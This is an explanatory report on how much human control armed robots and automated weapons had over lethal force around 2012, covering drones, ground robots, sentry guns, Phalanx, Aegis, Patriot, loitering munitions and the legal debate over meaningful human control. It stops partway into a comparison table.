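# Human control over lethal force in battlefield robots: practice in 2012 and the meaning of meaningful human control

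## Who decides what when a weapon is fired?

Armed robots include uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats that carry weapons, as well as guns and missiles that can find and hit targets with little human help. In 2012, people steered and fired most of them remotely, but a smaller group, mainly for air defence, could fire without a person choosing each target. Since 2013, diplomats, soldiers and campaigners have argued over how much of an attack humans must control. Much of the debate is about "meaningful human control", a proposed requirement that people have more than nominal control over attacks. To understand both the practice and the debate, one needs to know what tasks an attack involves and which of them a machine can take over.

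### The steps of an attack

The US armed forces' targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides the handling of a target during operations into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means detecting a possible target, which an aircraft's targeting pod or a special forces patrol may be the first to spot. Crews then fix the target by turning more sensors on it to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. Next they track it. If they lose it, they must fix it again, and may have to find it again first.

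Most of the judgement happens in the step that the manual calls "target". Staff check the object against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may fire) and the list of things nobody may strike. They estimate the likely harm to civilians, match a weapon to the target and present options to whoever has the authority to approve them. This step therefore includes what most people would call two separate acts, selecting a target and deciding to attack it. In the next step, engagement, the order goes out, the firing unit has to receive and understand it, and checks on the target's identity continue until the engagement is over. Assessment covers whether the weapon hit, what damage it did and whether to strike again.

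According to the manual, finding, fixing, tracking and assessing rely heavily on sensors, while targeting and engaging rely heavily on labour and decisions. Machines therefore fit most easily into the four sensor-based steps, but they can also perform the other two. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) cites Phalanx, a ship's gun in service since 1980, which searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses the kill with no operator input during the engagement. Incoming missiles are military targets by their nature, and civilians are mostly absent where such guns operate.

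The legal checks are much harder to hand over to a machine. In 2014 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, gathered 21 states and 13 independent experts in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. In its report of the meeting, the ICRC (2014) concluded that no existing software could make the qualitative judgements the law requires, and that none was likely to in the foreseeable future. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari wrote that it was still widely agreed that current systems could not weigh civilian harm against military gain.

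People also do part of the selecting before a weapon of this sort is launched. They choose the category of target, set how close a match must be, and build the target profile, the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a target, such as a radar signal or a heat shape. Sari describes selection as a process of narrowing down that people begin and the machine finishes.

### Remote, automated, autonomous

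With a remotely operated weapon, a person at a distance chooses the target and orders the firing. Armed drones have mostly worked this way, so an article in the Australian Army Journal, *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, places them outside the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The debate about autonomy centers on these two steps, known as the critical functions, though in 2014 the ICRC also listed acquiring and tracking among them. The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons in much the same way, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the American definitions depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

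Engineers often also distinguish automatic systems from autonomous ones. A speaker at the Geneva meeting said that automatic systems follow fixed rules to do a specific task, while autonomous ones work out if, when and how to act by reasoning from probabilities, which brings in uncertainty. The speaker expected future weapons to mix the two. The distinction helps in judging how well a user can foresee what a weapon will do, but it does not settle whether the weapon counts as an autonomous weapon system. A landmine follows a very simple rule, yet the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) classes it as a rudimentary autonomous weapon because a person or vehicle sets it off and nobody intervenes.

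Autonomy in flying is separate from autonomy in choosing targets. Autopilots have flown military and civil aircraft for many years, and a drone can follow its route and land by itself without choosing anyone to attack. A gun bolted to a ship's deck does not navigate, but it may still pick its targets and fire. The ICRC therefore excludes from its definition any weapon whose autonomy lies only in navigation or in "locking on" to a target that somebody chose beforehand. It also excludes decision-support systems, software that proposes targets or actions to people but does not itself fire.

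States are seeking a common definition through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that they agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert talks on autonomous weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts has continued the work since 2017. The group spent two years on whether the definition should require a weapon to "identify" a target as well as select and engage it. The word was removed from the draft in May 2025 and restored that December, but Sari complains that nobody settled what selecting a target consists of.

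A second set of terms describes where the person stands in relation to the machine's cycle of sensing and firing. A person "in the loop" must approve each attack. A person "on the loop" can stop an attack that the machine has begun. If the person is "out of the loop", the machine needs no approval and nobody is in a position to stop it. A weapon with someone on the loop is still an autonomous weapon system, because it will carry out the attack if the supervisor does nothing.

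A human "in the loop" may have chosen the individual target, or only the group or area it was in. The ICRC's 2014 report matched the term to the American category of semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its example was a homing munition that flies to a location and then searches for tanks. A person has chosen the group, but the munition selects which tank it hits.

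### One vehicle, three arrangements

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. An army receives a report that an enemy armoured personnel carrier is using a road that skirts a village, and assigns a captain to destroy it.

In the first version, she flies an armed drone by remote control. At 14:00 she sees the carrier beside an orchard, 400 metres from the nearest house. She knows which vehicle it is, where it is and what else is in view, but not who is in the house or whether anyone is under the trees. Her commander approves the strike. At 14:05 she looks again, sees that the road is empty and fires. During the missile's few seconds of flight she can still see the carrier, so she would notice if a tractor pulled up beside it, though perhaps too late to do anything. Afterwards she sees what the missile hit. She may be wrong about any of this, but her knowledge is about a specific vehicle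 at a specific time.

In the second version, software on the drone searches the road for anything that fits a stored profile of the carrier's shape and heat. Until it finds something, the captain knows only the profile, the stretch of road and the morning's intelligence. At 14:05 the software finds a match, marks it on her screen and starts a ten-second countdown, during which she can stop the shot. She now knows which object the software has picked and can see its surroundings, but she has only those ten seconds to take in a scene she was not studying. The missile launches if she agrees with the match, but also if she is still deciding or the radio link has dropped. In a paper for the CCW's experts, the ICRC (2019) treated supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate as "absolute minimum requirements", and added that the design must leave enough time for meaningful intervention.

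In the third version she only activates the weapon, a loitering munition that flies in circles over an area until it finds a target. At 14:00 she launches it into a square four kilometres on each side, where it will search for the same profile for two hours. She knows the profile, the limits of the square, the time limit and the morning's intelligence. At 14:50 the munition dives. The captain does not know that it has found anything. She cannot tell whether the target is the carrier she had in mind, another carrier or a farm machine with a similar outline, or who is standing next to it. She may learn the result later from a patrol or another drone.

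Step by step, the work divides like this:

| Step | Captain selects and fires | Captain can veto | Captain only activates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Captain, through the camera | Software | Software |
| Identify | Captain | Software; captain can check | Software |
| Track | Captain | Software | Software |
| Select | Captain | Software, within a category people chose | Software, within a category people chose |
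| Decide | Captain and commander, about this vehicle | Captain at the start, with ten seconds to reverse it | Captain, before any target has appeared |
| Fire | Captain | Software | Software |
| Assess | Captain | Captain | Someone else, later |

### What the law requires, and of whom

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to all three versions. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. According to the ICRC, armoured personnel carriers generally qualify by their nature, but a civilian vehicle that soldiers have requisitioned to reach the front qualifies only while they are using it.

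Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The test is what the attacker could reasonably foresee before launching, including indirect harm such as the effects of damage to a city's water or power supply. The rule on precautions puts the other two rules into practice. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target proves to be civilian or the expected harm excessive.

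These duties fall on people. The treaty that sets them out, Additional Protocol I of 1977, assigns the main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC holds that commanders and combatants must judge whether their attacks are lawful and answer for that judgement. The captain therefore has the same duties in the third version as in the first, but far less information for meeting them.

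For the ICRC, the attack in the third version begins when she activates the munition. She must therefore be satisfied at 14:00 that every strike it could make anywhere in the square during the two hours will be lawful, whatever triggers it. If she could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to set it off, activating it is an indiscriminate attack and therefore unlawful. The rule on precautions may also require her to use the remotely operated drone instead, if she has one, because a person can still stop it from firing at the last moment.

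Sari disputes the timing. He divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one classified. Before launch, the captain can establish that carriers of this type are lawful targets. But at 14:00 the munition has not found anything, so she cannot confirm that the object under the sensor at 14:50 will be a carrier and not, to use Sari's example, an ice-cream van. That part of the duty remains after launch, and only the machine can carry it out. Sari adds that if a human had to make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, and the ICRC does not claim that.

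Sari is right that nobody can verify an object that has yet to appear. The ICRC's approach can still work where the user can rule out all unlawful strikes, such as over open water with no civilian shipping nearby, which is why the ICRC wants tight limits on targets, area and duration. The captain cannot rule them out beside a village. Sari accepts that machines cannot yet weigh civilian harm against military gain, so his reading allows only weapons that return the decision to a person or break off the attack whenever civilians or their property are at risk. Her munition does neither, so she should not launch it on either view.

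## What did remotely operated armed robots do in 2012?

The armed robots that did most of the killing in 2012 were aircraft, remotely controlled like the captain's drone. In a House of Commons debate that December, an MP said that between 76 and 80 countries had uncrewed aircraft, depending on who was counting, but that only Britain, the United States and Israel used armed ones in military operations (Parallel Parliament, 2012). American forces also had thousands of ground robots but had armed almost none of them. Israel and South Korea had put remotely fired guns on their borders, though many writers have described the South Korean one as autonomous.

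### From surveillance to impact

The two main American types were the MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. Predators could fire Hellfire missiles, while Reapers carried Hellfires and 500-pound precision-guided bombs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2013). The US Air Force had somewhat over 200 Predators and Reapers in total at the time, and Britain flew five Reapers in Afghanistan.

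Each flight needed two crews. A crew near the runway in Afghanistan handled take-off and landing over a direct radio link. Once the aircraft was up, they handed control to a second crew, often in Nevada, who flew it by satellite. The satellite link added a delay of a second or two between moving a control and seeing the result on the screen. That delay hardly matters to a pilot circling a village from several thousand metres up, but it makes landing dangerous.

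In the second crew, the pilot flew the aircraft and released its weapons. A sensor operator in the next seat ran the camera and the laser. An intelligence coordinator kept them in touch with analysts elsewhere, who could watch the same video.

Remotely operated armed robots were used mostly for surveillance. A crew might follow a car or watch a compound for hours, then hand over to the next shift without firing. openDemocracy reports that by 31 August 2013 the Royal Air Force's Reapers had fired 418 weapons in more than 50,000 hours of flying, or about one every 120 hours.

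The crew needed approval to strike. When supporting troops, they usually worked with a joint terminal attack controller, who was qualified to direct air strikes from the ground or from a command post. The controller described the target and gave its location, the positions of friendly troops and any restrictions. The crew read back the critical details and checked that everyone meant the same building or vehicle. The ground commander approved the attack, and the controller passed on the clearance to fire with the words "cleared hot". Strikes planned in advance against a particular person needed approval from a higher level of command. The pilot, as commander of the aircraft, could still refuse to fire.

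The pilot then pulled the trigger, and the sensor operator held the laser on the target. A Hellfire missile steers toward laser light reflected from whatever the beam hits, so it went where the sensor operator pointed. It could take twenty or thirty seconds to arrive from several kilometres away. If a child walked into view early in the flight, the sensor operator could move the laser to an empty field and the missile would follow. In the last few seconds it was too late to divert the missile, and the video the crew watched was always slightly delayed.

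The aircraft's autopilot held height and course and flew between points the crew had set. Software could keep the camera on a moving vehicle once the sensor operator had selected it. If the satellite link failed, the aircraft followed a preloaded route until the crew regained contact. But it did not look for targets to attack, and it could not fire without the pilot's command.

Philip Dunne, a British defence minister, told MPs that every weapon released by a British drone was "under the command of a professional pilot" bound by the rules of engagement. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Anas Sarwar and Philip Dunne* also records his account of a strike on 25 March 2011, when a Reaper crew attacked two pick-up trucks carrying explosives in Afghanistan, killing two insurgents and four Afghan civilians. The crew had a live picture and chose the trucks as their target. An inquiry found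 that they had followed their procedures and the rules of engagement. Dunne's statement about pilots covers who decided to fire, but not how much the crew could know.

The ministry's terminology also emphasised the pilot. It preferred "remotely piloted air systems" to "drones", and the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Remote Control* (2014) used the ministry's phrase in its full title. openDemocracy complained that the committee had adopted the ministry's language instead of the accepted term. Whatever its public relations appeal, the phrase correctly indicated that a pilot fired the Reapers' weapons in 2012.

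### How many strikes?

The best figures for 2012 are for weapons released in Afghanistan. Air Force drones released 506, compared with 294 the year before. Releases by all aircraft fell by about a quarter over the same period, according to AFCENT's *Combined Forces Air Component Commander 2010-2015 Airpower Statistics*, published by the Air Force command responsible for the region. Putting the two sets of figures side by side gives the drones' share:

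| Year | Weapons released by all aircraft | Released by Air Force drones | Drones' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5,100 | 279 | 5.5% |
| 2011 | 5,411 | 294 | 5.4% |
| 2012 | 4,083 | 506 | 12.4% |

In 2012, crewed aircraft still released about seven of every eight weapons, but the drones' share had more than doubled in a year, partly because crewed aircraft were releasing fewer.

One strike can involve several weapons, since a crew may fire two missiles at one vehicle. Reports at the time often confused strikes with weapons released. A news page from the Revolutionary Association of the Women of Afghanistan, RAWA (2012), gave 294 drone "strikes" for 2011, exactly the Air Force's figure for weapons released. The page, which appeared before the end of 2012, also gave 333 for that year.

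The number of British drone strikes is harder to establish. Common Dreams' *Revealed* (2012), which carried an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, put the British share of missiles fired by drones in Afghanistan at almost four in ten in 2011 and over a quarter in 2010 and 2012. The Ministry of Defence would not publish the number of strikes, and it warned the Bureau against calculating it by comparing British and American data, because the two forces had different rules of engagement. The American totals may already include some British releases, so adding British releases to the 506 could count some twice.

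The military figures also leave out the CIA, which ran its own drone campaign in Pakistan. RAWA gave an estimate of 338 CIA strikes there over eight years. That number counts attacks, so it cannot be compared directly with the Air Force's.

Even the official count was public only briefly. Avrupa Times' *Air Force removes RPA airstrike number* reports that the command began publishing monthly drone figures in October 2012, promising more detail about drone operations. The February report, released on 7 March 2013, had a blank space in place of the drone figures. The figures had also disappeared from earlier reports on the Air Force's website, where they were still available on 16 February. The figure of 506 is still known because journalists had already reported it.

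### Ground robots

The typical military ground robot of the period carried a camera and a gripper and was used to deal with bombs. The two best-known American models were the PackBot and the TALON, both small tracked machines. A US military news story, DVIDS's *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'*, quotes an Army employee named Mero who had used the TALON in Iraq. He said soldiers drove it by remote control from up to half a mile away, usually when there was a roadside bomb. They also sent it ahead to check whether somebody was waiting to set off an explosion. Technicians could often repair a damaged one and return it to duty quickly.

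By August 2007 the US Army and Marines had more than 5,000 ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, only a handful of them armed, according to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2007), a column on a military news site. The armed robots included SWORDS, a TALON robot with a gun on top. It normally carried a 5.56 mm light machine gun with 350 rounds, but could take a heavier machine gun, a sniper rifle or a grenade launcher.

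SWORDS fired only when its operator identified a target on the robot's video and pressed a button, as officials explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. Bob Quinn of Foster-Miller, which made the robot, said the operator differed from an ordinary soldier only in that his weapon was up to half a mile away instead of at his shoulder.

The Army sent three armed robots to Iraq in the summer of 2007. The journalist Stew Magnuson later recalled in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the obvious use was to send a robot around a corner or into a building ahead of the troops, but they were never used that way. Senior Army leaders were uneasy about the safety of using them on combat missions, and Magnuson reported in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that they were sitting behind sandbags instead of patrolling the streets. *Gun-toting robots*, a short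 magazine item, says that a child with a baseball bat could have defeated the machine, and that users had orders to keep the robots in fixed positions, partly because of "involuntary movements."

The robots had gone to the 3rd Brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division in Iraq. In October 2007, StrategyPage's *Infantry* column reported that the brigade's commander had asked for 20 more and that the Army already had another 80 on order. But the science-fiction magazine Strange Horizons reported that the Army had cut all funding for the project and had never allowed the robots to fire. The magazine is a weak source on military matters, but its report fits what Magnuson learned from Foster-Miller, and none of the other accounts describes SWORDS firing in combat. The US Army was still testing armed ground robots in 2012.

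At a conference in 2008, Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground-force programmes, said that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move." The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) presented this as a thwarted rebellion in which SWORDS had apparently tried to aim at American soldiers, and this is the story people tend to remember. Both the manufacturer and the Pentagon denied that there had been a dangerous malfunction in the field. Fahey's words are consistent with the "involuntary movements" in the magazine item, so some unintended movement probably did occur somewhere. But a gun mount moving without an order is a fault rather than the selection of a target. The episode is evidence that an operator can lose control of a remotely operated weapon, and it has no bearing on whether SWORDS was autonomous.

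### Guns that stayed in one place

Remote control was easier to trust when the operator did not also have to drive the weapon. Many armoured vehicles already had a roof-mounted machine gun that a soldier inside could aim and fire using a screen. Israel put similar technology into a line of unmanned towers around Gaza, after attackers had repeatedly targeted its border patrols.

StrategyPage's *Infantry* column of December 2008 describes the towers, called Sentry-Tech. Each was about 15 feet tall and 6 feet across, with cameras and other sensors and an armoured shelter on top that hid a 12.7 mm machine gun. The operators, mostly women soldiers, worked at a central post. When the sensors picked up an intruder, an operator had to open the top of the tower and bring out the gun before anyone could fire it. The operator then looked through the gun's own camera, which worked at night and could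 magnify the image.

South Korea wanted something similar for the demilitarised zone (DMZ), the strip of land between it and North Korea. Samsung Techwin developed a sentry gun called the SGR-A1. When the government unveiled it, the Commerce Ministry said it could distinguish people from vehicles at 1.2 miles by day and half that at night, sound an alarm, and fire a machine gun or rubber bullets. The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border* also reports the minister's hope that it would replace soldiers in front-line units. Needing fewer soldiers was a large part of the attraction. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) notes that the robots might allow the government to shorten the two years of military service required of young Korean men.

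The army halted its plans to replace guards with sensors and armed robots along parts of the border after a first, year-long trial ended in autumn 2007, according to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008). The sensors had failed to detect refugees or North Korean troops trying to cross.

A second trial began in the summer of 2010, at a guard post in the central part of the zone. The gun now had a 40 mm grenade launcher as well. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) reported that the army would put more of the robots along the zone's whole 250 kilometres if the trial went well. According to a Korean news report reposted as *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2014), the robot was meant to detect heat and movement and alert a command centre, where an operator would try to identify the intruder over the robot's camera and audio link. If the operator couldn't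 identify the intruder, the operator could order the robot to fire.

A person therefore decided whether to fire, but could do so without knowing who the target was. The justification is that nobody has an innocent reason to be in the DMZ. Alexander Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, writes that there are no civilians there, that most North Korean refugees go through China, and that Samsung's engineers programmed the robot to treat any human in the zone as an enemy. But some refugees may still cross the DMZ, and the testers in 2007 had wanted the sensors to detect them.

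### Could the SGR-A1 fire by itself?

Velez-Green also sets out the evidence that the gun had an autonomous mode, in which a person would only supervise it. In 2007 Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, said that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot was able to make the decision. He also cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, several large news organisations, and a report that California Polytechnic State University wrote for the US Office of Naval Research.

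Samsung Techwin has repeatedly denied that its robots can fire on their own. In 2007 the company said that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said that the robots could watch automatically but "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". In 2013 the company was still saying that a human in a remote bunker must decide to fire, according to TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*. The procedure reported from the 2010 trial is consistent with these statements. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) also listed South Korea's border guns among remote-controlled weapons.

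The case for an autonomous mode is weaker than the number of sources suggests. Several news organisations carried the claim, but that does not make it more certain. Yoo's "should" could just as well describe a principle that his team had built into the machine. The university's report is the most substantial source, but Velez-Green cites no test of the gun and no South Korean military document. The denials are not conclusive either. Velez-Green argues that neither the company nor the government could have admitted to an autonomous mode after the bad press about killer robots. This is a good reason to give the denials less weight, but it is not evidence that the mode existed. He concludes that "we cannot be sure", which still seems right.

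The SGR-A1 could detect people by itself, and the army tested it at the border with an operator who gave the order to fire. None of these accounts describes it shooting at anyone. How many were in place in 2012 is less clear. TribLive wrote in 2013 that Samsung's subsidiary was still planning to deploy them, while Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that several were reportedly in operation.

The dispute is hard to settle from outside because both versions of the gun would have the same cameras, software for recognising people and machine gun. They would differ in whether a detection can trigger the gun directly or has to wait for an operator, and that may depend only on a setting. Experts quoted by TribLive suggested that an operator could hack the robot so that it made its own lethal decisions. The SGR-A1 that the army tested in 2010 was remotely operated, but it already did most of what an autonomous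 weapon would need to do.

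## Which weapons of 2012 fired without a person choosing each target?

South Korea's border gun may have needed only a change of setting to switch from remote control to autonomy. Many air defence weapons had such a setting in 2012, and their crews used it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defence systems. Far fewer countries had weapons that went out and searched for targets, such as Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars. For all of these weapons, people decided in advance what kind of target could be hit, but nobody had to pick out the particular missile, radar or tank.

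### Phalanx

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun mounted on a ship's deck, with its own radars and computer. It is the ship's last defence against anti-ship missiles. Navies began looking for weapons of this kind after Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967.

The crew loads the gun, turns it on and puts it in automatic mode. NavWeaps, a website about naval weapons, describes what happens next. A search radar turning 90 times a minute picks up an object at ten nautical miles (18.5 km), and the software starts tracking it and applies three tests:

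- Is the object getting closer?
- Could it hit the ship, given its heading and speed?
- Is its speed between the set minimum and maximum?

The gun ignores anything that fails one of these tests. If several objects pass, the software ranks them, handling up to six at a time. A second radar locks onto the target at five miles, and the gun opens fire at about two miles. It fires 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute, depending on the version.

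During the burst, the radar follows the missile and the stream of bullets. The computer measures the gap between them and moves the gun to close it. The gun stops firing when the target disappears from the radar or abruptly changes speed and direction as it breaks up. The system then turns to the next threat or goes back to searching. A full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 20 seconds at the faster rate, after which the crew has to reload.

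None of the tests identifies the object. Many military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a radar query with a coded "friend" signal, but Phalanx does not recognise the signal. A friendly aircraft flying towards the ship at the wrong speed could therefore pass all three tests. The crew has to keep friendly aircraft clear or take the gun out of automatic mode.

The crew can watch the engagement from a panel in the ship's combat information centre and override the gun to make it stop firing. They can change the speed limits beforehand. They can also choose manual mode, in which the gun still finds and assesses threats and recommends firing, but an operator has to fire it.

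Things have gone wrong with the Phalanx in both manual and automatic modes. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors, and its Phalanx never fired. According to NavWeaps the gun was on standby, but the captain said it was in manual mode and he could not switch it to automatic in time, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*. In 1991 the USS Jarrett's gun was in an automatic mode when the nearby battleship Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material, to decoy an Iraqi missile. The gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri, injuring nobody. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. That gun was under manual control, and the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early.

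### Aegis, Patriot and Iron Dome

Larger air defence systems have longer ranges, so their crews have more time and more choice about how much to automate. According to SIPRI, these systems can run with an operator either in the loop or on the loop. SIPRI assumes that close-in guns such as Phalanx normally have the operator on the loop, but warns that too little information is public to compare systems in detail.

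Aegis is the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers. It connects the ship's weapons to a radar that can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty* explains that a separate computer applies "tactical doctrine", a set of software rules that the ship controls, to the radar picture. A rule might pick out anything approaching low and fast from a certain direction.

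The crew decides how much these rules may do. They can use the system to sort and display tracks, then choose the targets and weapons themselves. They can approve a target and let the system handle the remaining steps. Or they can switch on rules that launch missiles at any track that fits, unless somebody intervenes. According to SIPRI, crews use the fully automatic mode only to defend the ship against anti-ship cruise missiles. An Aegis ship may therefore need a person's order to fire at a distant aircraft but not at an incoming sea-skimming missile.

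Patriot is an American land-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies the objects its radar detects, largely by how they fly, and ranks the threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must order each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires at qualifying targets unless the operator stops it. The choice of mode depends on the type of threat and how close it is. A ballistic missile leaves much less time to respond than an aircraft does, and its path is much easier to recognise. Crews using Patriot and crews using Aegis have shot down aircraft by mistake.

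To reduce that risk, crews load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into air defence systems and mark out zones where it is safe to fire. Larger systems often query transponders as well. A correct reply identifies a friendly aircraft, but an aircraft that does not reply may be an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Iron Dome, which Israel first used in 2011, defends towns and bases against rockets and shells. It calculates where each rocket will land and whether it is worth using an interceptor, so a rocket heading for an empty field can be left to fall. People decide where to put the battery, which areas to protect and which mode to use. If the mode requires approval, an operator also decides whether to launch, but has only seconds to do so after the software has worked out which rockets are worth intercepting. Israelis living closest to Gaza get about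 15 seconds' warning of a rocket.

The same equipment can thus be a decision-support system for a crew or part of an autonomous weapon, depending on its mode. A navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes another American shipboard system that combines radar tracks, ranks the threats and recommends when to engage. In automatic mode, it fires the weapons itself.

### How long does a crew have?

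The usual justification for automatic mode is speed. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, writes for the US Navy that these weapons provide automated responses faster than human reaction times. A simple calculation shows how far this is true:

Time available = distance at detection ÷ missile speed − time for detection and tracking

Suppose a ship detects a missile 20 km away, flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound. The missile will arrive in 67 seconds. Suppose also that the radar and computer need ten seconds to establish a reliable track, and that the gun opens fire when the missile is 3.7 km (two nautical miles) away, 12 seconds before it arrives. The crew then has about 44 seconds to decide.

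These figures are illustrative, but 20 km is realistic for a missile flying just above the sea, because the horizon hides it until then. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see such a missile is roughly 4.1 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. A radar 10 metres up sees a missile at 3 metres from about 20 km. Detection can also come later, and some missiles fly at several times the speed of sound:

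| Detected at | Missile speed | Time to impact | After 10 seconds' tracking | Time to decide | If four arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 300 m/s | 67 s | 57 s | 44 s | 11 s each |
| 10 km | 300 m/s | 33 s | 23 s | 11 s | 3 s each |
| 20 km | 900 m/s | 22 s | 12 s | 8 s | 2 s each |
| 10 km | 900 m/s | 11 s | 1 s | None | None |

An alert operator could approve a single shot in 44 seconds, and probably in 11, so reaction time alone does not rule out human approval. Approval becomes hard when several missiles arrive at once, when they are very fast, or when a surprised crew spends the first half-minute working out what is happening. The operator may also need to check with someone else that the object is not a friendly aircraft.

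Tanks have even less time to react. Some carry active protection systems, which detect an incoming rocket or missile and fire something at it just before it hits. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is launched from at least 400 metres away. All 17 models in its survey, the oldest of which dates from 1978, were designed to detect, select and engage targets without human approval.

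Because time is short, crews decide early. When they expect an attack, they switch to automatic mode, which authorises a period of firing instead of a particular shot. On the Stark, that decision came too late or not at all. Supervision can limit a mistake but may not prevent it. Phalanx fires 50 to 75 rounds a second, so an operator who notices an error only when the gun starts firing is too late to stop the first few dozen rounds.

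### Weapons that went looking for targets

The Harpy attacks on its user's initiative, so lack of time does not explain why no person chooses each of its targets. Israel developed it after its 1982 war in Lebanon, in which Israeli forces used decoy drones together with radar-homing missiles to defeat enemy air defences. Radar crews can protect themselves from such missiles by switching off their radars, but a munition that stays in the air, as the Harpy does, can attack when they switch them on again.

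Before launch, people set the area in which the Harpy may attack. It flies there along a programmed route, turns on its seeker and searches for radar signals, which are its target profile. If it finds more than one, it can follow preset priorities. It then dives into the radar and explodes. The area can be large, and the original Harpy can search for roughly two to three hours. Its operators cannot call it back, and it destroys itself if it finds no target.

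This is close to the third version of the captain's attack, with a radar in place of the armoured carrier. A radar signal is much more distinctive than a vehicle's outline, and an air defence radar is almost always a military objective. But the seeker detects only the radar. It cannot distinguish a radar in an empty field from one beside a block of flats, so the people who choose the area have to judge what else might be there.

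The Harop, a later Israeli model, can also send pictures back to an operator, who can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. According to SIPRI, users seem to keep its fully autonomous mode for radars and prefer human supervision for targets such as armoured vehicles. Germany, Britain and the United States all began developing autonomous loitering weapons but cancelled them. Cost, technical problems and controversy over letting machines choose targets all contributed. SIPRI reports that the US Air Force was reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

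CAPTOR, an American naval mine whose name is short for "encapsulated torpedo", could wait much longer. Aircraft, ships or submarines laid it in deep water, where it was moored to the seabed and listened for its target profile, the sound of a submarine. It was built to ignore ships on the surface. When a submarine came within about a kilometre, the capsule released a torpedo that searched for the submarine and chased it. The mine could stay active for months, and nobody could stop it from a distance. The navy that laid it had to keep its own submarines away.

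CAPTOR entered service in 1979, and the US Navy had largely or entirely retired it by 2012, so it is better evidence of what navies had already accepted than of practice that year. It attacks submarines, nearly all of which are warships, so it is less likely to hit a civilian vessel by mistake than a mine that attacks surface ships. But because it stays active for a long time and cannot detect that a ceasefire has begun, it could still attack after one.

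Sensor-fuzed munitions work much faster. The best-known American version is a bomb that scatters 40 small discs over a group of vehicles. Each disc spins above the ground while its sensor searches for the heat of an engine, then fires a slug of metal down through the roof of whatever it finds. Discs that find nothing are meant to destroy or disable themselves. The target profile is a hot vehicle, and later versions also use a laser to check its shape. The discs cover an area a few hundred metres across and search for only seconds. Nobody can recall them, but whoever ordered the attack normally knows that enemy vehicles are there. The main danger is that a civilian lorry in the same column may look much like an army one.

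States have sometimes treated a munition's ability to find a target as a safeguard for civilians. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter explosives over an area, but exempts those with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each one can detect and engage a single target. Some European artillery shells with two sensor-fuzed submunitions qualify, but the American bomb does not because it carries 40 discs.

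Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile is similar. Its operators can guide it with a laser or assign it an area to search by radar for armoured vehicles. It reportedly rejects cars, buses and buildings. In radar mode nobody controls it after launch, so the operators must first assess whether civilians or friendly forces are in the area.

### What limited these weapons

The main weapons differ on four features that affect how well their users can foresee and control an attack:

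| Weapon | Target type | Surroundings | Duration | Ability to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
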